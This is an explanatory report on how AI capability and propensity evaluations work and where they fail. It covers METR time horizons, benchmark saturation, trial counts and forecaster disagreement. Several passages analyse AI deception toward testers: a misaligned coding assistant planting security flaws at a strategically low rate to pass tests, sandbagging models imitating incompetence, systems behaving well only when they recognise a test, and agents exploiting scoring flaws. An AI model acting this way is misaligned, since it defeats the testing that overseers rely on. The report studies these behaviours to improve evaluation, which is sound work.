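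In their simulation, Bova and colleagues assume that spending falls, based on earlier models of technology races and the short time that developers gave outside testers. They expect this to happen when there are no third-party evaluations, so the simulation is an argument for funding testers whose budgets don't depend on a developer's release schedule. But money wouldn't remove every obstacle they list. A company working to a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms, or report a system's risks only after applying unproven safeguards.

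### Many dangers instead of one

Nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests as the model defines it. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two third-party evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that the reported pass rates were not enough to calculate the tests' sensitivities. The numbers in the table are therefore illustrative and cannot be used to estimate how late today's tests notice danger.

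A single scale is also a strong simplification. Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities, such as long-term planning together with deception, and a system could pose a moderate risk on each scale but a severe risk when its abilities are combined.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, do not use a scale. They ask how likely the next session with a system is to produce a kind of failure that testers have never seen. This resembles the classic problem of estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The standard answer, the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions have produced 12 kinds of failure that appeared only once, the chance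 of a new kind in the next session is about 1.2 percent.

A developer who checks this figure after every session and stops when it looks low will tend to stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. This limit was tighter than limits based on the Good–Turing estimate when tested on records of real coding sessions with AI agents. It gives developers a principled rule for when to stop testing, but it treats all failures alike. A 1 percent chance of a new failure might be acceptable for a formatting error but not for an attack on a power grid.

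The method also needs test sessions that resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the testers know. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses unsafe behaviours whose triggers are rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that is driven in a snowy region after very little testing in snow. If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000, testers who sample at random need about 300,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers who think of snow can seek it out, so the result is most worrying for triggers that nobody has thought of or that somebody has hidden.

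### False alarms and failed tests

The estimate in the 2024 model is the highest level detected, so a single false alarm could make it too high. If 20 tests lie above a system's true level and each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 33 percent chance that the estimate will be too high. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false alarms, though they accept that in practice some do.

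The model also leaves its estimate unchanged after negative results. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, works out when negative results are strong enough to support a claim that a capability is absent. If a system fails every trial, testers need at least 299 independent trials to be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below 1 percent, and at least 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 percent. Testing several capabilities at once requires even more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them.

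*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) follows up on the 2024 model and uses successes and failures together. Bova started from METR's data on time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the system has a 50% success rate. In the data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. Bova then simulated testers who drop the hardest tasks when money is short, and asked when they would notice a system reaching a horizon of about two weeks.

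Whether testers noticed danger in time depended on how they scored the results. Those who used a weighted success rate, which is close to common practice, noticed late or not at all unless they had nearly the full budget. Those who fitted a curve relating success to task length, as METR does, noticed on time even after large budget cuts. This suggests that better scoring could replace some of the spending. But the simulated systems' success rates followed the same type of curve that the testers fitted, so extending it from easy tasks to hard ones was bound to work fairly well. Real systems might not follow such a curve on two-week tasks.

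The simulation also assumed that time horizons double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, time horizons double more than twice as many times during the same delay in building new tests.

### Systems that underperform on purpose

Bova and colleagues leave deliberate underperformance out of their formulas but list it among the reasons sensitivity may fall at higher levels of danger. The table rows with a drop above level 6 only roughly represent this, because a system that is trying to pass will respond to the tests themselves.

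*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* works through an example with a coding assistant that developers will test on 1,000 tasks and then use on 10,000. Before testing, there is an even chance that it is misaligned and wants to plant security flaws. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in a fixed 1 percent of tasks, a clean test record would reduce the chance that it was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If it instead chooses its rate strategically but can't tell tests from real use, its best choice is to plant a flaw in about one in 1,000 tasks. It then passes testing 37 percent of the time and, when it passes, plants ten flaws on average during use. After a clean record, the probability that it is misaligned is still about 27 percent.

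Ten times as many tests would make the system correspondingly more careful, so it would still pass about 37 percent of the time. But it would plant only about one flaw after testing, so the extra tests would reduce the harm. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes an earlier economic model with a similar logic, in which enough disguised tests either expose a misaligned system or force it to behave.

This benefit disappears if real use often contains unmistakable signs that it is real. The assistant can then behave perfectly until it sees such a sign, so the tests reveal nothing, however many there are.

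Testers could also look for underperformance in the scores themselves. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models a system that goes through 50 tasks, with each response scored from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). The testers withdraw the system if its total reaches a limit, and otherwise it is free to do as it likes afterwards. A dangerous system does best by holding back, and a statistical test compares its scores with those of a system that really is incapable. With a limit of 500, the test distinguishes the two almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, which leaves room for just one extremely dangerous response, a dangerous system has to imitate incompetence so closely that the test becomes almost useless, even when passing gives it only 100 further steps of freedom.

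A stricter (lower) threshold therefore leaves more chances to detect the crossing in Bova and colleagues' model, but in Dyer and colleagues' model it makes a system that knows the threshold harder to catch. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping systems unaware of how strict the test is. This could make if-then commitments harder to enforce, because outsiders can hold a developer to a threshold only if they know it. A developer could publish the level of danger that triggers a response but keep the test questions and pass marks secret, provided an outside evaluator could check them.

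## Which test results forecasters say would change their minds

The government in the worked example had a single set of probabilities, but real decisions involve people whose probabilities differ widely, so a result that alarms one person may not concern another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice asked forecasters which future findings would change their minds about AI risk, and by how much.

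### Eight weeks of argument

The more detailed study is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and the wider effective altruism community recommended most of the concerned group.

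All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. They then read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, where four months of discussion didn't change either side's views much.

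This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34 percent reported a shift, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### How to score a question

Evidence might bring people to agree when argument doesn't. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that events could settle, mostly by 2030. They chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was.

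Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. They call one score "value of information", but it measures how far an answer would shift someone's beliefs on average, not how much it would improve a decision. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks it 35 percent likely that AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent. To be consistent, she must then lower it to 15.7 percent if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. She can't expect to move in a particular direction, so the score counts the size of the move:

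value of information = Σ P(answer) × [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Here p is her present estimate, q is her estimate after the answer, and the sum runs over "yes" and "no". With logarithms to base 10, Alice's question scores 0.0045. A crystal ball that showed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so the question is about 2 percent as informative. The logarithms give weight to changes at the low end, where a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can matter more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

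The other score, "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be once they knew the answer to a question. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another at 40 percent, but both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would nearly end their disagreement. This question gets 99.3 percent of the maximum score. A negative score means the answer would probably leave them further apart.

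### The question that narrowed the gap most

The best question for bringing the two camps together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

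For the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

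Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance of a "yes" and report that the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or about 5 percent. They calculated that reduction on the logarithmic scale, while a plain weighted average of the two later gaps gives 21.7. Either way, learning the answer to one of the strongest questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to reduce the disagreement by roughly one point.

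The direction of the change is more troubling than its size. Blake and Yael would disagree more if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. They would converge only if evaluators found nothing, because Yael would then be less worried, but that result is also the one most likely to give false reassurance. Evaluators using weak tests would also find nothing, as Bova and colleagues' model shows. The question was about what evaluators would conclude, not what the models could really do, so Yael's drop to 19.4 percent makes sense only if the evaluators looked hard enough.

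A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance. One sceptic doubted that it would mean much, because a model might barely have the three abilities and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would be more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Others would be a little less worried, because testing good enough to catch dangerous abilities by 2030 would be good news. A few thought the two effects might cancel out.

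### Findings that would move almost nobody

Six questions had no value for the median participant in either group, and two of these directly concern evaluation. One was whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median concerned participant thought this 80 percent likely and the median sceptic 10 percent, but neither would have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it happened.

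This doesn't show that such a law would be useless. Most participants seem to have considered everything they could infer from its passage, including that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. That inference could offset the benefit of the tests in their forecasts. They also spent no more than ten minutes on the question.

The other question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing sub-goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. One concerned participant thought this behaviour would not be very hard to demonstrate, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have done so. Propensity evaluations in which the testers build the scenario may therefore persuade few people who aren't already convinced. The sceptics gave more weight, though still very little, to whether a developer would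 try to disable one of its own expensive systems after that system had sought power.

Who reports a finding matters as well. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, and this question would widen the disagreement more than any other. Sceptics may similarly discount a test report from an organisation they associate with the other camp, so a testing body probably needs both camps' trust to be credible.

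### What experts and superforecasters want to see

In the institute's other study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about plausible events that would change their estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction. They then turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, judge how informative each one was.

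They then compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative. For questions about 2050 to 2070, the difference was elevenfold but not statistically significant.

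A question about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively scored highest, at 6.3 percent of the crystal ball's score. A question about AI systems taking basic freedoms from many people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year, was second at 3.6 percent. The best of the popular questions scored only 0.28 percent, so a question can be nine times as informative as the usual one and still score low.

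The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence. The samples were small, and the experts were all highly concerned about risk while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from those views rather than their training.

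If the pattern holds, capability and propensity evaluations would mainly inform people who are already worried, while sceptics would learn more from societal impact evaluations and incident records. Waiting until the sceptics are convinced would then be dangerous, because the event that would change their views most is one that safety testing is supposed to prevent.

### Small changes in belief can still decide a release

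The scores are small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of their estimate ever rising above 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly points out that if two people could expect a single question to settle most of their dispute, they would already disagree less.

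The study also considered each question separately, but several years of testing would produce many results. Together, these could shift forecasts more than any one result would, though by less than the sum of their separate effects if the results tended to agree.

The forecasts weaken Anthropic's argument from three scenarios, which relies on measurement to reveal how hard alignment is. The forecasters expected to learn little about the chance of catastrophe from seven years of tests for dangerous abilities. But that chance also depends on politics and how people use AI, so they could still learn more about alignment itself from the tests.

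If-then commitments hold up much better, as an invented example shows. A developer has to decide whether to release a system next month. Releasing it is worth 10 if it can't help anyone make a weapon and −100 if it can, and holding it back is worth 0. The developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it can, so releasing it without a test has an expected payoff of 4.5. A test that catches four in five dangerous systems and never gives a false alarm raises the expected payoff to 8.5, if the developer holds the system back after an alarm and releases it otherwise.

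Suppose an alarm would also raise a concerned forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 20 to 21 percent. On the study's measure, the test would then be worth about 0.003 percent as much as the crystal ball. The forecaster would learn almost nothing from the test about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, yet the test nearly doubles the developer's expected payoff.

People may not need to agree on the risk from AI by 2100 to agree on policy. One sceptic thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. For someone with that view, a test that brought the camps' forecasts closer together would have no policy value, but one that showed which system was dangerous could be very useful.

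### Whether anyone has changed their mind since

All these scores come from people predicting their own reactions, and they may predict badly. The median concerned participant expected their estimate to fall from 25 to about 22.8 percent if evaluators had found nothing by 2030, but the group's median fell by five points within the eight weeks. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing policy response to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 drew attention to the subject.

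Short-term events have not yet shown which camp to trust. On the 38 near-term questions from the institute's earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that surveys experts repeatedly, which should make real changes of mind easier to see if readers interpret the answers correctly. After criticism of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected how it presented a figure of 23 percent for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched the rapid scenario, not the probability of rapid progress. Comparing that figure with an ordinary probability from a later survey could suggest a change of mind that never happened.

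The forecasts date from 2023, so they can't show how either camp took the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. A break-in doesn't settle the question on which Blake and Yael came closest, because a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models could also sustain themselves and evade deactivation. A concerned participant could treat such an incident as most of the evidence needed for a "yes", while a sceptic could point to the abilities that nobody had yet demonstrated.

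## What experiments show about measuring capabilities

Testers learn less about an AI system's abilities when it fails a task than when it succeeds, but a developer arguing that a system is too weak to be dangerous has only failures as evidence.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a system breaks into a practice computer, testers have a lower bound on its ability, because they know it can do at least that much. An upper bound is a level the system cannot exceed, however anyone trains, equips or instructs it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that tests of behaviour can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a system can do.

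The main example is from 2024 and involves GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, it exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data than its allotted memory can hold. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws in a single attempt and 100 percent when allowed several attempts.

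A thousand more trials with the old tools would have measured the 5 percent more precisely, but they would not have shown the testers that 71 percent was possible. Similarly, the 299 failed trials that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask for put an upper limit on how often a system succeeds only when people use it in one particular way.

Testers who are worried about misuse only have to be better than the likely attackers at getting the system to perform, so they don't need a true upper bound on its capabilities. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the system further on the dangerous task. But they lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and they may never have had one over a hostile state. A misaligned system acting on its own is harder to assess because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, it might use abilities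 that no human tester has drawn out.

Newer evidence suggests that the effect of the set-up ranges from small to large. When METR changed the software it uses to run its tests, it compared five models on the same tasks under both systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. Only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with one system than the other. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's guess that later models, which developers train to act independently, might depend less on scaffolding. But METR was replacing one carefully built system with another, so its comparison can't show how far a poor set-up would understate a model's capabilities.

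ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, gave a very different result in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. Two years after the GPT-4 Turbo case, a tester using only the standard software would still have greatly underestimated a leading model.

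### Whether warning signs come first

Developers hope to get around the missing upper bound by watching for precursors, lesser abilities they expect a system to acquire before a dangerous one. If a system lacks the precursor, they assume they can safely make it somewhat more capable before testing again. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if precursors exist, testers can measure them, and the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is long enough for a test to fall within it.

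Suppose a developer tests its AI system every three months and treats breaking into a small practice network as a warning that the system will soon be able to attack real companies. If the second ability appears a year after the first, the developer has plenty of time. If it appears two months later, both may appear between one test and the next. If both depend on the same underlying skill, such as keeping track of a long plan, they may appear together, in which case testing more often won't provide a warning.

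A discovery about how to use existing models, such as better scaffolding, could have the same effect by improving the precursor and the dangerous ability at once. If a system is misaligned, testing it only after training may also be too late, because a powerful system could do damage during training or while the company is using it internally.

AI progress has been fairly regular. METR's time horizons rose at a steady rate between 2019 and 2025, with no jump sudden enough to make planning impossible. A developer can use such a trend to decide when to start testing more often, with a safety margin in case the danger comes early. This is the best reply to the concern that the gap between warning and danger may be short, but it doesn't solve the problem of two abilities arriving together.

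The trend is also an average over many software tasks, so it can't show when a particular ability will appear. The average itself depends on the start date and the set of tasks. METR's doubling time is 89 days measured from 2024, 131 days from 2023, and 196 days from 2019. With the older set of tasks, the figures from 2024 and 2023 would have been 109 and 165 days.

Barnett and Thiergart still see a use for testing. They write that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken". If the lower bound on a system's capabilities is already in the dangerous range, that is a good reason to act, even if the upper bound is unknown. They argue against treating the absence of such a result as permission to continue.

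### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to put the capabilities of very different models on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then lets an AI agent (a model with tools that works through a task step by step) try each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The curve can be written as

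P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and b equal to 1, an agent would succeed at 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50 percent chance of success describes tasks of that length as a group, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

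In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample and that the tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. METR accepts much of this and says its human times are probably longer than an expert in the field would need, because its contractors come to each task with little background. Therefore, the number of hours shouldn't be taken literally, although comparisons between models can still be useful if the tasks are equally unrealistic for all of them.

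### Why the scale ran out in 2026

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. The results became much less certain as models approached the top of the range.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | Confidence interval |
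|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January figures, some of which it lowered in March after finding a mistake in its statistics. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could no longer precisely measure the limit of the model's abilities. The model was clearly better than earlier ones, but the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical accident.

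In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that its task suite could not reliably measure anything longer. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours might have received similar estimates.

An agent can sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring and get credit for a task it hasn't done, which makes its results harder to interpret. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

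If METR counts a cheated run as a failure, it gets a cautious estimate, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. A success gives a reliable lower bound on the model's capabilities only if someone has checked how the model achieved it. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

In its progress report for February 2026, METR already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", about a month after the suite's release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown almost fivefold between that report and the paper.

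Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on the new suite, which has much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a second-hand account, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one working week.

METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its researchers judged none of the designs useful. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. For now, AI progress is making tests obsolete faster than AI systems can help replace them, and evaluators still need skilled people to write new ones.

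### Do tests lag behind capabilities?

A hard benchmark can quickly become useless for comparing the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had a claimed score of 98 percent, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

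ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. People can solve all of its puzzles, but the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra got its 62.7 percent with the standard software in September. The rise is large, though Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* warns that models don't all take the test with the same configuration, so only scores from the same software are properly comparable.

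Published summaries can also fall behind. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in 2025 why the International AI Safety Report needed an update within its first year. Since the report's publication, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 percent.

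These cases support only part of the objection that evaluations lag. Both benchmarks registered the improvement as it happened, and in neither case did anyone notice a danger threshold too late. But the cases do show that tests are useful for only a short time. The harmful lag begins when models reach the top of one test and lasts until a harder one is ready, as it did for METR between February and November. Funding can shorten that lag if evaluators build the next test before they need it.

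Researchers keep introducing replacement benchmarks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November that covers cybersecurity, biology, chip design and eight other fields, and the best model scored 12 percent. That seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, but ARC-AGI-3 left even more in March.

Tests will stop being useful even sooner if AI speeds up AI research. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

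Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also depends on scores from well-specified tests, so it could be wrong if progress on those tests differs from progress on research.

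### Faults in the tests themselves

A score can also mislead because the test is broken. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs, and developers used it for years as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6 percent of the set. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

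The audit implies that at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark was faulty. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored at most about 84 percent. Faulty checks make a model look weaker than it is, while problems it has already seen make it look stronger. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different problems and different models.

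Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut the top tier from 50 problems to 43. The rise from 5 to 98 percent was therefore measured on two slightly different tests, but the corrections are far too small to explain most of it.

In these two cases, auditing existing tests changed what their scores meant, so a government that pays for test suites should also pay for audits.

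### Benchmarks and real work

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to what a model can do outside it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At Google, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was 16 minutes after an adjustment for unclear assignments. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Experts work faster than METR's contractors, which explains some of the difference, but the essay estimates that this accounts for a factor of ten at most.

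In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on work done by Epoch's own staff. The six included the two that lead Epoch's overall index of capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Even so, the models are improving at real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' unaided success rate on tasks of that length rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. These figures are OpenAI's estimates of its own products' performance, and work that looked finished sometimes needed a lot of correction.

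Poor results on real office tasks are only weak evidence that a model is safe. The 16-minute figure matters to an employer who wants dependable work, but an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked may be content with a 35 percent chance per attempt, because four independent attempts would give him an 82 percent chance of at least one success. Breaking into a computer is also more like a benchmark than office work is, because the attempt clearly succeeds or fails.

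### A trial with people

An uplift study can use harmless laboratory work as a stand-in for making a biological weapon, which testers can't let novices attempt. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

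In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. The models of the time already did well on written biology tests, so a tester who relied on those tests might have expected a clear benefit. The hands-on work seems to have held participants back even when they had good written advice.

But the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with anything from AI help cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to nearly tripling it. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, and it didn't test people with some training.

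The larger limitation is the age of the models. The novices used systems from mid-2025, when a leading model such as o3 had a time horizon of about two hours. By the month the paper appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

A larger trial would give a clearer answer. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. Recruiting and supervising them would take longer, so the models would probably be even further out of date when the results came in. Researchers could save time by measuring how far each person gets instead of counting only those who finish, and by having the laboratory and volunteers ready before a new model arrives.

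## What experiments show about measuring behavioural tendencies

The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, which covers how AI systems treat the interests of animals, distinguishes capability tests from propensity tests by whether recognising the test helps a model pass it. Knowing that a physics problem comes from a test doesn't help a model solve it, but a model that recognises a test of honesty may be able to pass just by giving the answer its testers hope for. The rule is imperfect, since a model that is hiding an ability also gains from recognising a capability test. Still, it shows that propensity evaluations are weakest at telling a well-behaved system from one that behaves well only during tests.

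### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose a government gives the hard scenario a probability of 0.2, and systems in the other scenarios pass an honesty test 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

P(hard | pass) = 0.2 × s / (0.2 × s + 0.8 × 0.9)

where s is the chance that a hard-scenario system passes.

| Chance that a hard-scenario system passes | Probability of hard after a pass | Probability of hard after a failure |
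|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.11 |

If hard-scenario systems pass 20 percent of the time, a pass cuts the probability of the hard scenario to about 0.05. If they pass 85 percent of the time, a pass cuts it only to 0.19, and the government has learned almost nothing. A government that assumes 20 percent when the true figure is 85 percent will estimate the probability of the hard scenario at little more than a quarter of what it should be, which is the error the false-reassurance objection describes.

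A failure is still informative. Even in the 85 percent row it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.27, and a real failure comes with a transcript, so testers can read what the system did and try to reproduce it. How informative a failure is depends on harmless systems rarely failing. If half of them failed, a test that caught 80 percent of hard-scenario systems would raise the probability to only 0.29, instead of 0.67. In the bottom row a failure actually lowers the probability, because systems that recognise the test fail less often than honest systems that occasionally slip.

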